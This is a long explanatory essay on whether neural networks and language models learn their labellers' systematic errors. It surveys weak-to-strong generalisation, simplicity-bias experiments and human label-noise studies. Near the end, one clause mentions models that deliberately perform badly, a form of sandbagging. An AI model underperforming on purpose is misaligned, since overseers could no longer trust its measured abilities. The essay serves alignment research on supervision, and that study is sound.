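Networks well below the threshold can't fit many exceptions. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), small networks fitted mostly the correctly labelled images and almost none of the mislabelled ones. A network at the threshold has only one way to fit all the labels, according to the forum essay *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, and that way is likely to be bad because it must also fit the noise. A larger network has many ways to fit them, and training can find a simpler one.

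The second fall in error gives Turner's view some support, since fitting the same wrong labels causes fewer errors on other inputs when the network is larger. Arpit and colleagues likewise found that the best network size for MNIST was larger when the training set contained noise, although they saw no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10. But the error can fall far from its peak without reaching zero. The residual networks that repeated their training errors were already large enough to fit every label. Nakkiran and Bansal do not expect such networks to approach the best classifier, even if the data and the network grow together, as long as the networks still fit every training label.

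A similar peak can occur during the training of a single network, but the evidence conflicts. *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing* (2021) reports that the peak appeared on CIFAR-10 only when the test labels were noisy as well as the training labels. With clean test labels, the error stopped falling for a while. The peak may matter little for large language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak generally does not appear in studies of how these models improve with size, perhaps because early stopping and similar measures remove it.

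### Evidence for a simplicity bias

The description-length argument for item 20 needs networks to prefer simple functions among those that fit. The best direct evidence comes from asking what functions a network computes before any training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue that many more settings of the parameters produce simple functions than complex ones. If P(f) is the chance that random parameters give the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of its complexity in bits, the relationship is roughly

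P(f) ≤ 2^( −a × K(f) + b ), where a and b are constants

This resembles Solomonoff's weighting of programs by their length, but it is a property of the network's design.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether the bias improves generalisation. They used functions that map seven bits to one bit. Such a function has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits describes it completely. They trained small networks on 64 of the inputs until the training error was zero, then tested the networks on the other 64. They could weaken the bias by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range, which left the network's design unchanged.

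Networks with a stronger bias towards simple functions did much better than weakly biased ones when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance. The strength of the bias matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each bit of complexity. If each function's probability halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and complex functions do not dominate. In the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, but there were so many complex functions that training often found one.

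These experiments support the premise behind item 20, at least for very small problems. A network learns its target only from the labels, so a labeller who consistently applies a wrong rule sets a different target function. If the rule is simple enough, the bias that helps the network learn the correct function should also help it learn the rule. However, the strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, so a network might miss part of a labeller's rare habit if the training examples did not force it to learn that part.

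It is less clear that this simplicity is description length. Mingard and colleagues estimated complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is based on repeated pieces in the string of outputs, as file compression is. A short program can generate a long run of the binary digits of π, but the digits contain few such repetitions, so they score as nearly random. Other measures gave similar results, so the experiments show a preference for regular functions, but not that networks find every function with a short program.

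The experiments with wrong labels suggest another difference between networks and the ideal learner. In the earlier bit-counting, the sender and the receiver both had the training pictures, so the sender could identify an exception by its place in the list. A network has no such list and must identify the exception by its appearance. Marking out a region that holds one typical picture in N takes about log₂ N bits, and halving the region takes one more. A preference for short descriptions would therefore leave each region at about 1/N of all pictures. With q × N exceptions, the regions would together cover about a fraction q of all pictures, and the network would get about that fraction of new pictures wrong. This argument is rough, but its result is close to the error rates measured by Nakkiran and Bansal, and by Mallinar and colleagues. A network could thus have a strong simplicity bias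 and still repeat random errors.

Solomonoff's learner avoids most of these errors because it takes a weighted vote among many programs, and different programs would put the regions in different places. Mingard and colleagues present evidence that, among functions that fit the data, ordinary training finds each one about as often as random sampling of the parameters would. If so, a trained network is like one program drawn from the collection rather than a vote among many. But even a vote would not remove a systematic error such as misreading slanted 1s, because nearly all the heavily weighted programs would make it.

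## Whether the pattern of errors matters when their number is fixed

A rise in test error does not by itself show that a network has learned its labellers' habits, because networks that fit every training label repeat random errors as well as systematic ones. A more direct test keeps the number of wrong labels fixed and changes only which items are mislabelled. The choice of items should make little difference if networks filter out every kind of labelling error. But if they learn rules that predict the errors, errors that follow a visible rule should raise test error more than the same number of random errors.

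OpenAI researchers ran several tests of this kind in an appendix to the study that Turner cited against item 20. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used labels from one language model to train another. The *weak supervisor* is a less capable model that produces the labels, and the *strong student* is a more capable model that learns from them. In the main experiments the students usually became more accurate than their supervisors. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, measures by how much:

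PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on true labels. If the supervisor gets 70 per cent of new items right, the student gets 74 per cent right and the ceiling is 90 per cent, then the PGR is 0.2. A student that copies all its supervisor's mistakes has a PGR of 0.

### Supervisors that a student can imitate

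The simplest of these tests used SciQ, a set of science questions. Each item pairs a question with an answer, and the task is to say whether the answer is correct. Burns and colleagues ran the items through a medium-sized language model and recorded its internal features, a long list of numbers for each item. They then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the features, and left the language model unchanged.

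The supervisor was a probe that could use only the first k features. It was trained on 10,000 items with true labels and then used to label another 13,000. The student, a probe that could use more features, was trained on the supervisor's labels. The student could reproduce every one of the supervisor's predictions, right or wrong, by giving the extra features a weight of zero.

The students hardly improved on their supervisors, and they agreed with their supervisors on new questions much more often than the supervisors were right. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right, so the extra agreement consists of shared mistakes. Total agreement fell short of 100 per cent, probably because the students had limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

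Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's labels with the true labels, after flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The students now became much more accurate than the labels they were trained on.

In a third version, they took the labels of a supervisor with 300 features and flipped some of them at random. The student roughly matched the supervisor's original accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that the supervisor is right 75 per cent of the time and the experimenter flips a fifth of its labels, leaving only 65 per cent right. A student trained on these labels gets back to about 75 per cent because it removes the random errors but keeps the supervisor's own.

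The random errors disappeared here, although the networks in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments repeated them on new cats. This is probably because a linear probe has one weight per feature and cannot easily memorise thousands of individual exceptions. The probe suits this question well, since it can only learn errors that follow a pattern in the features. But the supervisor's errors were unusually easy to learn, because Burns and colleagues built the supervisor from the student's own features.

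### Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

The next test covered more kinds of error. For each of several language tasks, Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels with the same share of wrong answers. One came from a real weak supervisor. They made each of the other five by flipping as many true labels as the supervisor had got wrong. In the table, the ceiling model is the strong model trained on true labels.

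| Items with wrong labels | What a student could use to predict the errors |
|---|---|
| Those the weak supervisor got wrong | The supervisor's limitations |
| A random selection | Nothing |
| The longest texts | Length |
| The shortest texts | Length |
| Those on which the ceiling model was least confident | Difficulty |
| Those the ceiling model got right most confidently | Ease |

Burns and colleagues found that generalisation "can vary wildly" between these sets. With a real supervisor's labels, students often improved at first during training and later began to reproduce the supervisor's errors. When the errors were on the longest texts, students began to reproduce them much sooner. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout.

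The rule about long texts is the closest counterpart to the labellers who misread slanted 1s. It can be stated in a few words, refers to something visible in the input, and determines which items are mislabelled. An ideal learner that adopted it would have a PGR of about 0. The model fitted these errors quickly, as the description-length argument would predict, although the experiment did not measure description length. Text length may also be easy for a language model to detect for other reasons.

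Burns and colleagues went furthest in this direction by writing the supervisor's label into the input. They added "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to each item, or the same text with "incorrect", depending on the supervisor's answer. The average PGR across tasks was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 without the added text. They also tried a training method that rewards the student for being confident even when it disagrees with its supervisor. This normally gave a PGR of about 0.8, but only 0.046 with the label in the text, with large differences between tasks.

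Here the student can fit the training labels without learning the true rule. Both descriptions in the earlier bit count included K(T), the length of the true rule. "Repeat the label in the text" explains every training label without K(T) or any exceptions, so it has the shortest description almost from the start. The result shows what happens when the labels are trivial to imitate, but human raters do not normally include their labels in the question.

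Burns and colleagues conclude that predicting what a student will learn requires knowing both how accurate the labels are and how easily that student can predict the errors. They conjecture that if two strong models are equally good at a task, the better imitator will generalise less well from flawed labels. Random flips are the easiest case for a student, and Burns and colleagues consider them a poor stand-in for the mistakes of human supervisors.

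### Correct and incorrect mathematics

In a single-author preprint, *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) applied the same idea to complete worked solutions. Krestnikov trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, from scratch on text about arithmetic, factorisation, equations and differentiation. The models had 3.5 to 86 million parameters. In the main experiments, half the solutions were wrong. For some models, each wrong solution contained a random slip, such as a changed sign. For others, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed one false rule, for example that a × b equals a × (b − 1).

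Krestnikov tested each model on new problems, each paired with a correct and a wrong solution, by checking which solution the model gave the higher probability per character. In the first results, the smallest models trained with random errors gave the correct solution the higher probability in 65 or 80 per cent of pairs, depending on how he had arranged the training text, and the largest did so in 85 or 88 per cent. Models trained with a single false rule stayed near 50 per cent at every size. Adding a second false rule, and choosing between the two at random, raised the smallest model's score from 47 to 78 per cent. With ten false rules, it reached 88 per cent.

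These figures seemed to show that models discard falsehoods more readily when the falsehoods are harder to compress. Krestnikov later withdrew that conclusion, because comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time exaggerates how strongly models favour the truth. Suppose half the solutions are correct and the other half follow two false rules equally often. A model that only matches these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each false one 25 per cent. It will assign the correct solution a higher probability in nearly every pair, even though it has not filtered out any errors. Wentworth had raised the same problem about image classifiers that output only their most probable label.

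The latest version of the preprint therefore compares the correct solution with *all* the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced, and reports the correct solution's share of the combined probability of them all. If half the training solutions are right, a model that only matches frequencies scores 50 per cent. The table gives both measures for random slips when each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

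| Parameters | Pairs in which the correct solution wins, first runs | Correct solution's share against all possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65% | 19% |
| 12 million | 75% | 32% |
| 26 million | 81% | 44% |
| 86 million | 85% | 59% |

Only the largest model gives the correct solution more probability than frequency matching would. The smaller models' shares are low partly because these models are poor at mathematics. On a related test, a model of the smallest size that had seen no false rule scored only 64 per cent. When each problem appeared only once in the training text, the share was above 50 per cent for models with at least 12 million parameters and reached 59 per cent at 86 million. With one false rule, it stayed close to 50 per cent whether or not problems were repeated.

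The apparent effect of extra false rules vanished under the new measure. The smallest model's share was 48 per cent with either one or two rules, and 39 per cent with ten. In another test, Krestnikov changed how many constants a false rule required the model to store. When the number rose from one to 64, the largest model's share fell slightly, from 56 to 51 per cent. This is evidence against a model's preference for the truth growing steadily as the false system becomes longer to describe. The description-length argument for item 20 predicts only a threshold, the point at which an error rule saves more bits than it takes to describe.

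Clean test error depends on the answer a model writes. Krestnikov had the models write out solutions to 500 new problems by choosing the most probable character at each step, and checked the results with a mathematics program. Models trained with random slips solved 31 per cent of the problems at the smallest size and 53 per cent at the largest. Those trained with one false rule solved 21 and 36 per cent. The number of wrong solutions in training was the same, but at the largest size the model trained on consistent errors scored 17 percentage points lower. Some of this gap arises because random errors spread probability over different false answers, which makes the correct answer more likely to be the most probable one. The difference in accuracy is still real, but this is a reason not to call it a preference for the truth.

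### Which wrong answer, and when

Unlike the habit with slanted 1s, Krestnikov's single false rule is applied at random, with even odds, so the model cannot tell from a problem whether the solution will be correct or false. The rule determines only what the wrong answer will be. The closest match among image labels is class-dependent noise in which the wrong label is exactly as common as the right one.

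The score of about 50 per cent is therefore what we should expect from a model that matches frequencies. When Krestnikov made 60 per cent of the solutions follow the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs. At 80 per cent, it did so in 90 per cent. In these tests, a consistent falsehood had no special advantage, but it was not filtered out either.

Another experiment varied how well a model could predict *which* false answer would appear. For multiplication problems, Krestnikov added one of ten fixed amounts to the true product. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the amount. In harder versions, it depended on the sum of two or three such digits. He compared these with false answers drawn at random from a larger set, and with a formula that used every number in the problem and that no model learned. The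 models were larger, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. These are the results at 474 million, where 50 per cent again means frequency matching:

| What determined the false answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| A random draw | 54.9% |
| A formula using all the numbers, which no model learned | 54.8% |
| The sum of three digits | 48.8% |
| The sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| One digit | 43.4% |
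| A single false rule for every problem | 49.9% |

The contrast between a random draw, a single rule and one digit also appeared in the models with more than a billion parameters. Krestnikov concludes that predictability affects the share, while the length of the false system does not. The formula that no model learned is good evidence that predictability matters. It fit in a line of code but had the same effect as a random draw, so a short description of the errors makes no difference if the model cannot learn it.

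Predictability alone explains the rest of the table less well. The models hardly learned the three-digit version either, yet its share was six points below the random one. Perhaps the smaller set of false answers mattered. A share below 50 per cent can also mean that the model is less sure of the correct answer, without having moved towards the false system. Even in the one-digit version, the correct answer had 65 per cent of the probability that the models gave to it and the rule's false answer together.

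Krestnikov acknowledges other limits. Most of the evidence comes from one kind of artificial mathematics and from two to four training runs per setting. In an older network design with 413 million parameters, the truth had only a marginal advantage over random errors, so the effect may depend partly on the design. The experiments with random and predictable false answers did not use the same problems. He also replaced names in Wikipedia articles. When each name always became the same wrong name, models chose the true paragraph in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs. With random replacements the figure was about 70 per cent, but he draws no conclusion from this because the probability was split among so many false names.

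### Errors near a boundary and errors inside a class

Experiments with image classifiers can separate the two questions more cleanly, because an experimenter can control whether the picture affects the chance of a wrong label, the choice of wrong label, or both. Oyen and colleagues did this with their artificial clusters of points. In one version, every point had the same chance of a wrong label, but the wrong label was likely to be the class that the point most resembled. Choosing the wrong label this way made no statistically detectable difference to the network's accuracy compared with ordinary class-dependent noise.

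The results changed when the probability of a wrong label also depended on the input. Oyen and colleagues compared errors close to the boundary between two classes with errors far from any boundary, among the most typical members of a class. The errors far from any boundary did more harm, lowering accuracy substantially when only 10 or 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. Class-dependent noise with a single wrong label becomes serious only at 50 per cent.

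Consistent labelling errors add nearly one test error per wrong label when the pictures are clear, but far fewer when they are ambiguous. Suppose labellers call 100 ambiguous pictures "7" when 55 are really 1s and 45 are really 7s. A network that copies them gets 55 pictures wrong, but the best possible answer, "1" every time, would get 45 wrong, so the 55 bad labels cause only ten extra mistakes. If the labellers instead call 100 much clearer pictures "7" when 99 are really 1s, the best possible answer would get only one wrong, so the 99 bad labels cause 98 extra mistakes.

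This complicates the comparison with human labellers, who presumably make most of their mistakes on ambiguous pictures. It also means that "input-dependent noise" is too broad a term to describe a single effect. Two sets of labels may have the same number of errors, all predictable from the pictures, and still lead to very different accuracy.

Oyen and colleagues found smaller differences on real photographs. They mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, using a simple measure of visual similarity to make errors more likely for images that looked like another class. They then trained a 32-layer residual network with four methods designed for noisy labels. Accuracy with these errors was about a quarter of a percentage point lower than under class-dependent noise when 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, and about one point lower at 40 per cent. These differences come from averaging their published figures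 over the four methods and over one, two or five possible wrong labels.

At 60 per cent noise with one main wrong label, the order reversed, with average accuracy of 18 per cent under class-dependent noise and 32 per cent under image-dependent noise. The most-probable-label condition would explain this. At 60 per cent, class-dependent noise makes the wrong label the most probable one throughout a class, but if the errors are concentrated on certain images, the right label can still be the most probable one for the rest. Systematic errors are therefore worse than random ones when a minority of labels are wrong, but they can be less harmful when most are.

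### Mistakes by real annotators

All these experimenters invented their errors. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied real ones in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image, and treated the original labels as the truth. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has an error rate of 17 to 18 per cent with a single worker's label for each image, and 9 per cent with the majority label.

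If the workers had made independent mistakes spread evenly over the wrong classes, the majority vote would have left about 6 per cent of the labels wrong. The published rates also imply that all three workers gave the same wrong label to about 0.5 per cent of the images, or some 240 of the 50,000, compared with about three if the mistakes had been independent and evenly spread. Real errors therefore tend to coincide, so asking more people removes fewer of them than it would if they were random.

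Much of the pattern in labelling errors arises because certain classes look alike. Wei and colleagues found that workers often confused lorries with cars, and usually mistook animals for other animals when they mislabelled them. The pattern was stronger for some classes in a second set, which had 100 classes and 40 per cent of its labels wrong. For pine trees, shrews and trams, one wrong label was more common than the right one. A model that learned those labels perfectly would misclassify the typical pine tree, even with no information about the individual pictures.

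Accuracy depends on which images are mislabelled, as well as which classes are confused. Researchers can test this by creating artificial labels with the same transition matrix as the workers' labels, but choosing the affected images at random. This keeps the number of errors and the classes involved the same, so only the choice of images differs. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, cite Wei and colleagues' finding that networks trained on the human labels were up to 6 per cent less accurate than networks trained on such artificial labels. This is about as close as anyone has come to the slanted-1 comparison with real people.

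Lim and colleagues looked for the labels responsible for the difference. For a training image x with label ỹ, they used this definition of memorisation:

memorisation = P( network answers ỹ when x was in the training set ) − P( network answers ỹ when x was left out )

The score is high if a network gives an image's label only after training on that image. It is low if the network gives the label either way, because it has learned the answer from other images. To estimate how likely a network is to give the label with and without training on the image, they trained 1,500 networks with 34 layers, each without a random 30 per cent of the images under study.

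They had expected human errors to have lower memorisation scores than artificial ones, and at first sight they found the opposite. But a score can be low for two reasons. Many artificial errors had low scores because the networks did not give the wrong label even after training on it. With human errors, the networks more often gave the workers' wrong label a high probability whether or not they had trained on the image. In those cases, the networks had learned the labelling errors from some images and repeated them on new ones.

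The repeated errors formed tight groups of similar images. One contained deer that workers had labelled as horses, and others contained aeroplanes labelled as birds or ships. Lim and colleagues think that some of the "deer" may really be moose, which neither label describes, so some of the apparent errors may come from the original dataset. The grouping still shows that networks can learn a visual pattern in their labellers' mistakes even when nobody has identified it.

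They then made artificial errors of this type. They used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, to find groups of similar images within a class, and gave every image in a group the label of the nearest other class. They compared this *cluster-based noise* with a common method that puts the same number of errors near the boundaries between classes. These are the results for ordinary training:

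| Dataset | Wrong labels | Accuracy, errors near boundaries | Accuracy, errors in clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 84.4% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 46.6% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35% | 63.4% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70% | 47.1% | 17.5% |

Each figure is an average of three runs, with a spread well below one percentage point. The gap of 9 to 30 points agrees with what Oyen and colleagues found for errors far from the boundary, but here the data are photographs.

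Even so, the networks partly filtered out errors that followed a visual rule. A network that repeated every cluster error and made no other mistakes would get about 35 per cent of the test images wrong, but the error in the first row is only 25 per cent. The groups may have been clearer to CLIP than to a network that learned only from the noisy training images.

A method that corrected each image's label using the labels of its closest neighbours according to CLIP did much better. With 35 per cent cluster errors on CIFAR-10, it reached 92 per cent accuracy, or 93 per cent in a variant that averaged over 100 neighbours. The wider neighbourhood probably helps because it extends beyond the mislabelled group to similar images with correct labels. These results count against a strong reading of item 20, on which any capable learner must adopt every regular error in its labels. But at 70 per cent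 noise, when most of the neighbours also had wrong labels, both versions fell below 20 per cent accuracy and did worse than ordinary training.

### Errors in labelled text

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Working with Label Errors in NLP*, found a similar contrast in text. They took realistic errors from disagreements between annotators in datasets where several people had labelled the same item. In a part-of-speech task, for example, two annotators had mistaken the noun "advice" for the verb "advise". A random error might instead have labelled the word an adjective, which a person would be unlikely to do.

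Chong and colleagues found that language models pretrained on large amounts of text were robust to random errors but learned to repeat human errors when as few as 5 to 15 per cent of the labels were wrong. They selected human errors by three methods, and under the hardest of these, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels. In these experiments, pretraining did not reliably prevent models from learning their labellers' mistakes.

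Test labels with the same mistakes as the training labels can hide some of the damage, as in the example of the slanted 1s. Chong and colleagues found that with enough realistic noise, the measured accuracy could be higher than the true accuracy. Errors in the labels used to choose between models also did harm. In one example with film reviews, 5 per cent of these labels were wrong, and the model chosen with them had a true accuracy of 94.2 per cent, which ranked tenth out of 25 candidates. The model chosen with clean labels would have had 95.8 per cent.

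But the same study contains evidence that models avoid reproducing many real errors. Chong and colleagues ranked items by how badly a trained model's predictions matched the labels, and a large share of the real labelling errors appeared near the top. The model had not seen those items in training, so its predictions must have differed from the labels because of what it had learned from other items. Such a ranking can therefore expose mistakes that do not fit the rest of the data. Mistakes that the model has learned to predict will rank lower, so someone who checks only the top of the list will miss them.

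### Wrong pictures instead of wrong labels

A large study by Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared random label errors with errors from Google image searches and found that the search errors did less harm. They collected about 213,000 images and had three to five people check whether each image matched its search term. They then built training sets with either 100 classes of everyday things or 196 car models, in which 0 to 80 per cent of the examples were mislabelled.

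The way Jiang and colleagues built these sets may explain the result. They made random errors by changing an image's label, and web errors by keeping the label and replacing the image with one that a search had wrongly returned. Many of the replacements showed things that belonged to no class in the dataset. The replacements also tended to resemble the correct images more closely than a randomly mislabelled image would.

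Suppose a search for "ladybird" returns a toy car with a red roof and black spots. A network that learns to call such cars ladybirds has learned a systematic error, but this error will cause no mistakes on a test set without toy cars. The network may also learn something useful about red shells and black spots. In the notation used earlier, the web errors change P( j | x ) mostly for pictures x that the test never includes. By contrast, a deer that a worker mislabels as a horse resembles many deer in the test set. The toy cars are similar to the mislabelled images that Rolnick and colleagues added from another dataset, which also raised test error less.

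The studies also used different comparisons. Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with labels spread evenly over all the wrong classes. Wei and colleagues matched the artificial labels to the workers' confusions between classes, which isolates the effect of which images are mislabelled. Oyen and colleagues point out that replacing the images changes the inputs as well as the labels, so it is hard to tell which change produced the result. To separate the two, someone could add correctly labelled pictures like those the web mislabels to the test set, and check whether the networks that did well without them still classify the toy cars as ladybirds.

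## Whether stronger models copy more of their supervisor's errors

The description-length argument also implies that more capable models should copy more of their supervisors' mistakes, if richer concepts make an error rule shorter to state. Turner thought the main experiments of Burns and colleagues showed the opposite, while Wentworth read the same charts as support for Yudkowsky.

### GPT-4 as the student

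In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran these experiments on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and a series of smaller models with the same general architecture and pretraining data. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on true labels for half of the data and used it to label the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels and scored it against the true labels.

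The tasks came from language, chess and chatbot training. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, science and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions, half of which a model would get right by guessing. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best next move. In *reward modelling*, it had to predict which of two chatbot answers a human rater had preferred. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

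| Task | PGR with ordinary training | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Changes little |

A falling PGR does not by itself mean that larger students copy more. The ceiling rises with the size of the student, so PGR can fall while accuracy improves. This happened in a side experiment with photographs, where the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that got 56.6 per cent of the test images right. Burns and colleagues trained two students on its labels:

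weaker student: (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 0.58

stronger student: (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 0.42

The stronger student was more accurate but recovered less of its larger gap.

The chess experiments provide clearer evidence of harm. After fine-tuning on labels from much smaller supervisors, some large student models solved fewer puzzles than they had before any fine-tuning.

The reward-modelling results have a different limitation, because the "true" labels in that task are the raters' own preferences. A student that copied the raters' habits would therefore score better than one that ignored them. The task measures whether a student copies the small model's errors, but not whether it copies the raters' errors.

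### Agreement with the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor, because PGR does not separate copied errors from other errors. With ordinary training, the two agreed more often than the supervisor was right, so they shared some mistakes. But on the items the supervisor got wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller students did. Overall agreement also fell as students got larger in chess and reward modelling.

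Burns and colleagues found this surprising, since the larger students were trained to imitate the supervisor and had more capacity to do so. They suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors, at least from limited data. In one of their unsuccessful attempts to improve the students, they added random noise to the supervisor's labels. The students then imitated the supervisor less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

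The finding counts against the simple prediction that a larger model copies everything better. It is weaker evidence against item 20, because a small language model's mistakes may have no short description. To predict them, a student might have to learn which words the small model misinterprets and which facts it lacks. If describing these takes 10,000 bits and the error rate is 40 per cent, an ideal learner would need about 10,300 labels before the rule was worth learning. When Burns and colleagues instead planted errors on the longest texts, students learned them much sooner.

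Burns and colleagues warn that imitation may be easier to avoid in their experiments than it will be later. Their student models were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, but this did not teach them to predict the small language models that supervised them. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they will be more likely to simulate their human raters. The favourable trend with model size may therefore not carry over from model supervisors to human ones.

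### Accuracy during training

Measurements during training look less favourable. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. The student was learning something general about the supervisor's labels that made its answers to new questions worse. Ordinary memorisation doesn't explain the fall, because no example had yet been repeated.

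To estimate how much performance was lost, Burns and colleagues chose the best stopping point using true labels, which nobody would have in a real application. In reward modelling, stopping there raised PGR by about 0.05. In the language tasks, it raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end, and by about 0.10 compared with stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. The problem is hard to correct because, as the last comparison shows, a student can keep getting better at predicting its supervisor's labels after it has started getting worse at the task.

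This decline is compatible with the finding about agreement. A large student begins with much better knowledge of the task than its supervisor, so training can undo more of that knowledge. It can copy more mistakes as training continues and still finish with fewer than a small student.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying with the confidence-rewarding method described earlier, which uses this loss:

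loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the supervisor's label + α × mismatch with the student's own rounded answer

The weight α started at zero and rose over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Students agreed less often with the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few settings the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the supervisor. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for small students, as one would expect, because it reinforces the student's own predictions whether or not they are right.

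Another test suggests that a student model can copy errors without losing the information needed to answer correctly. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe with true labels on the model's features before any fine-tuning, and it got 72 per cent of the answers right. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the same kind of probe on true ones, it got 78 per cent. Full fine-tuning on true labels got 82 per cent. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's features, even though the model's own answers included copied errors.

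### What happens with more data

Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained in the ordinary way on unlimited data would copy its supervisor perfectly, but their datasets were too small for this to happen.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a much larger test using distillation, in which one language model learns from another's outputs. The experiments used between 8 and 512 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and included students larger than their teachers. A larger student had a lower loss than its teacher only when the amount of data was limited. With enough tokens, its loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. The proposed explanation is that the larger model can represent the teacher's function and learns it when given enough of the teacher's outputs.

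This supports the view that extra capacity does not remove a supervisor's errors in the long run. How much data this takes in practice is harder to judge. Human raters produce far fewer than 8 billion labels, but a habit that can be stated in one sentence should also take far fewer labels to learn than the complete behaviour of a language model.

### How many errors are copies

Wentworth tried to work out from the published charts how much of the students' error came from copying. He took the supervisor's accuracy on a language task to be about 60 per cent. The student seemed to agree with it on about 90 per cent of the items it got right. On the items it got wrong, agreement depended heavily on the student's size, and he chose a middle value of 70 per cent. The questions have only two answers, so agreeing with a wrong answer means being wrong:

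student wrong, supervisor right: 10% × 60% = 6%

student wrong, supervisor wrong: 70% × 40% = 28%

On this estimate, the student gets 34 per cent of all items wrong. Wentworth attributed 28 of those 34 percentage points to learning the supervisor's errors and concluded that copying was already the main obstacle to better performance.

Another commenter objected that this assumes the student would have got every one of those items right without the supervisor's influence. Some questions are hard for both models, and models with similar training have similar blind spots. Two models of the same size would make many of the same mistakes even if both had trained on true labels. To find the errors due to copying, one has to subtract the mistakes that the student would have made anyway:

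| Share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student would also make after training on true labels | Errors due to copying, as a share of all items |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 4% |

Models fine-tuned on true labels averaged 82 per cent, which allows a rough estimate. If that figure applied here, the student would have made errors on 18 per cent of items even with true labels, and the weak labels would account for the other 16 of its 34 points of error. If we also assume that training on true labels would not have made the student worse on the items its supervisor got right, copying accounts for between 10 and 16 points. This is only an illustration, because it combines averages from different sets of tasks. But it suggests that Wentworth's figure of 28 points is too high, though his conclusion may still be right, since most of the gap between the student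 and its ceiling would come from copied mistakes.

Turner replied that the trend mattered more than the level. As students became larger, they agreed with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, so they did not seem to be overfitting its errors more. The commenter's objection applies to this argument too, since a larger model makes fewer mistakes of its own on hard questions, and its agreement with the supervisor's mistakes would fall even if it copied no less. The relevant quantity at each size is the *excess* agreement:

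copying = agreement with mistakes after weak labels − agreement with mistakes after true labels

Suppose, with invented figures, that a small student agrees with 85 per cent of its supervisor's mistakes and would have agreed with 80 per cent if trained on true labels. A large student agrees with 65 per cent and would have agreed with 30 per cent. Agreement is 20 points lower for the large student, but copying, the difference between the two rates, rises from 5 to 35 per cent of the supervisor's mistakes. The published agreement charts do not include students trained on true labels, so we cannot rule out this pattern from them. PGR includes that comparison, so its rise on the language tasks is better evidence for Turner, while the PGR results for chess are evidence against him.

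A third commenter expected accuracy to level off, not fall, as student models get larger. Developers could stop training before the student learns its supervisor's errors, but they might have to stop so early that a larger model gained little. Suppose a student learns the task from 1,000 labels and begins to copy errors after 10,000. If a larger student reaches both points with a tenth of the labels, its best accuracy comes sooner but is no higher. If greater size speeds up learning the errors more than learning the task, the two points move closer together and the best accuracy falls.

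The commenter thought that developers could avoid a fall in accuracy on most typical tasks by choosing the stopping point carefully and having raters judge each step instead of the outcome. The commenter did not consider this obvious, and excluded models that deliberately perform badly. In the chess experiments with the smallest supervisors, accuracy was already roughly flat as students grew.

### Theories of which errors a student copies

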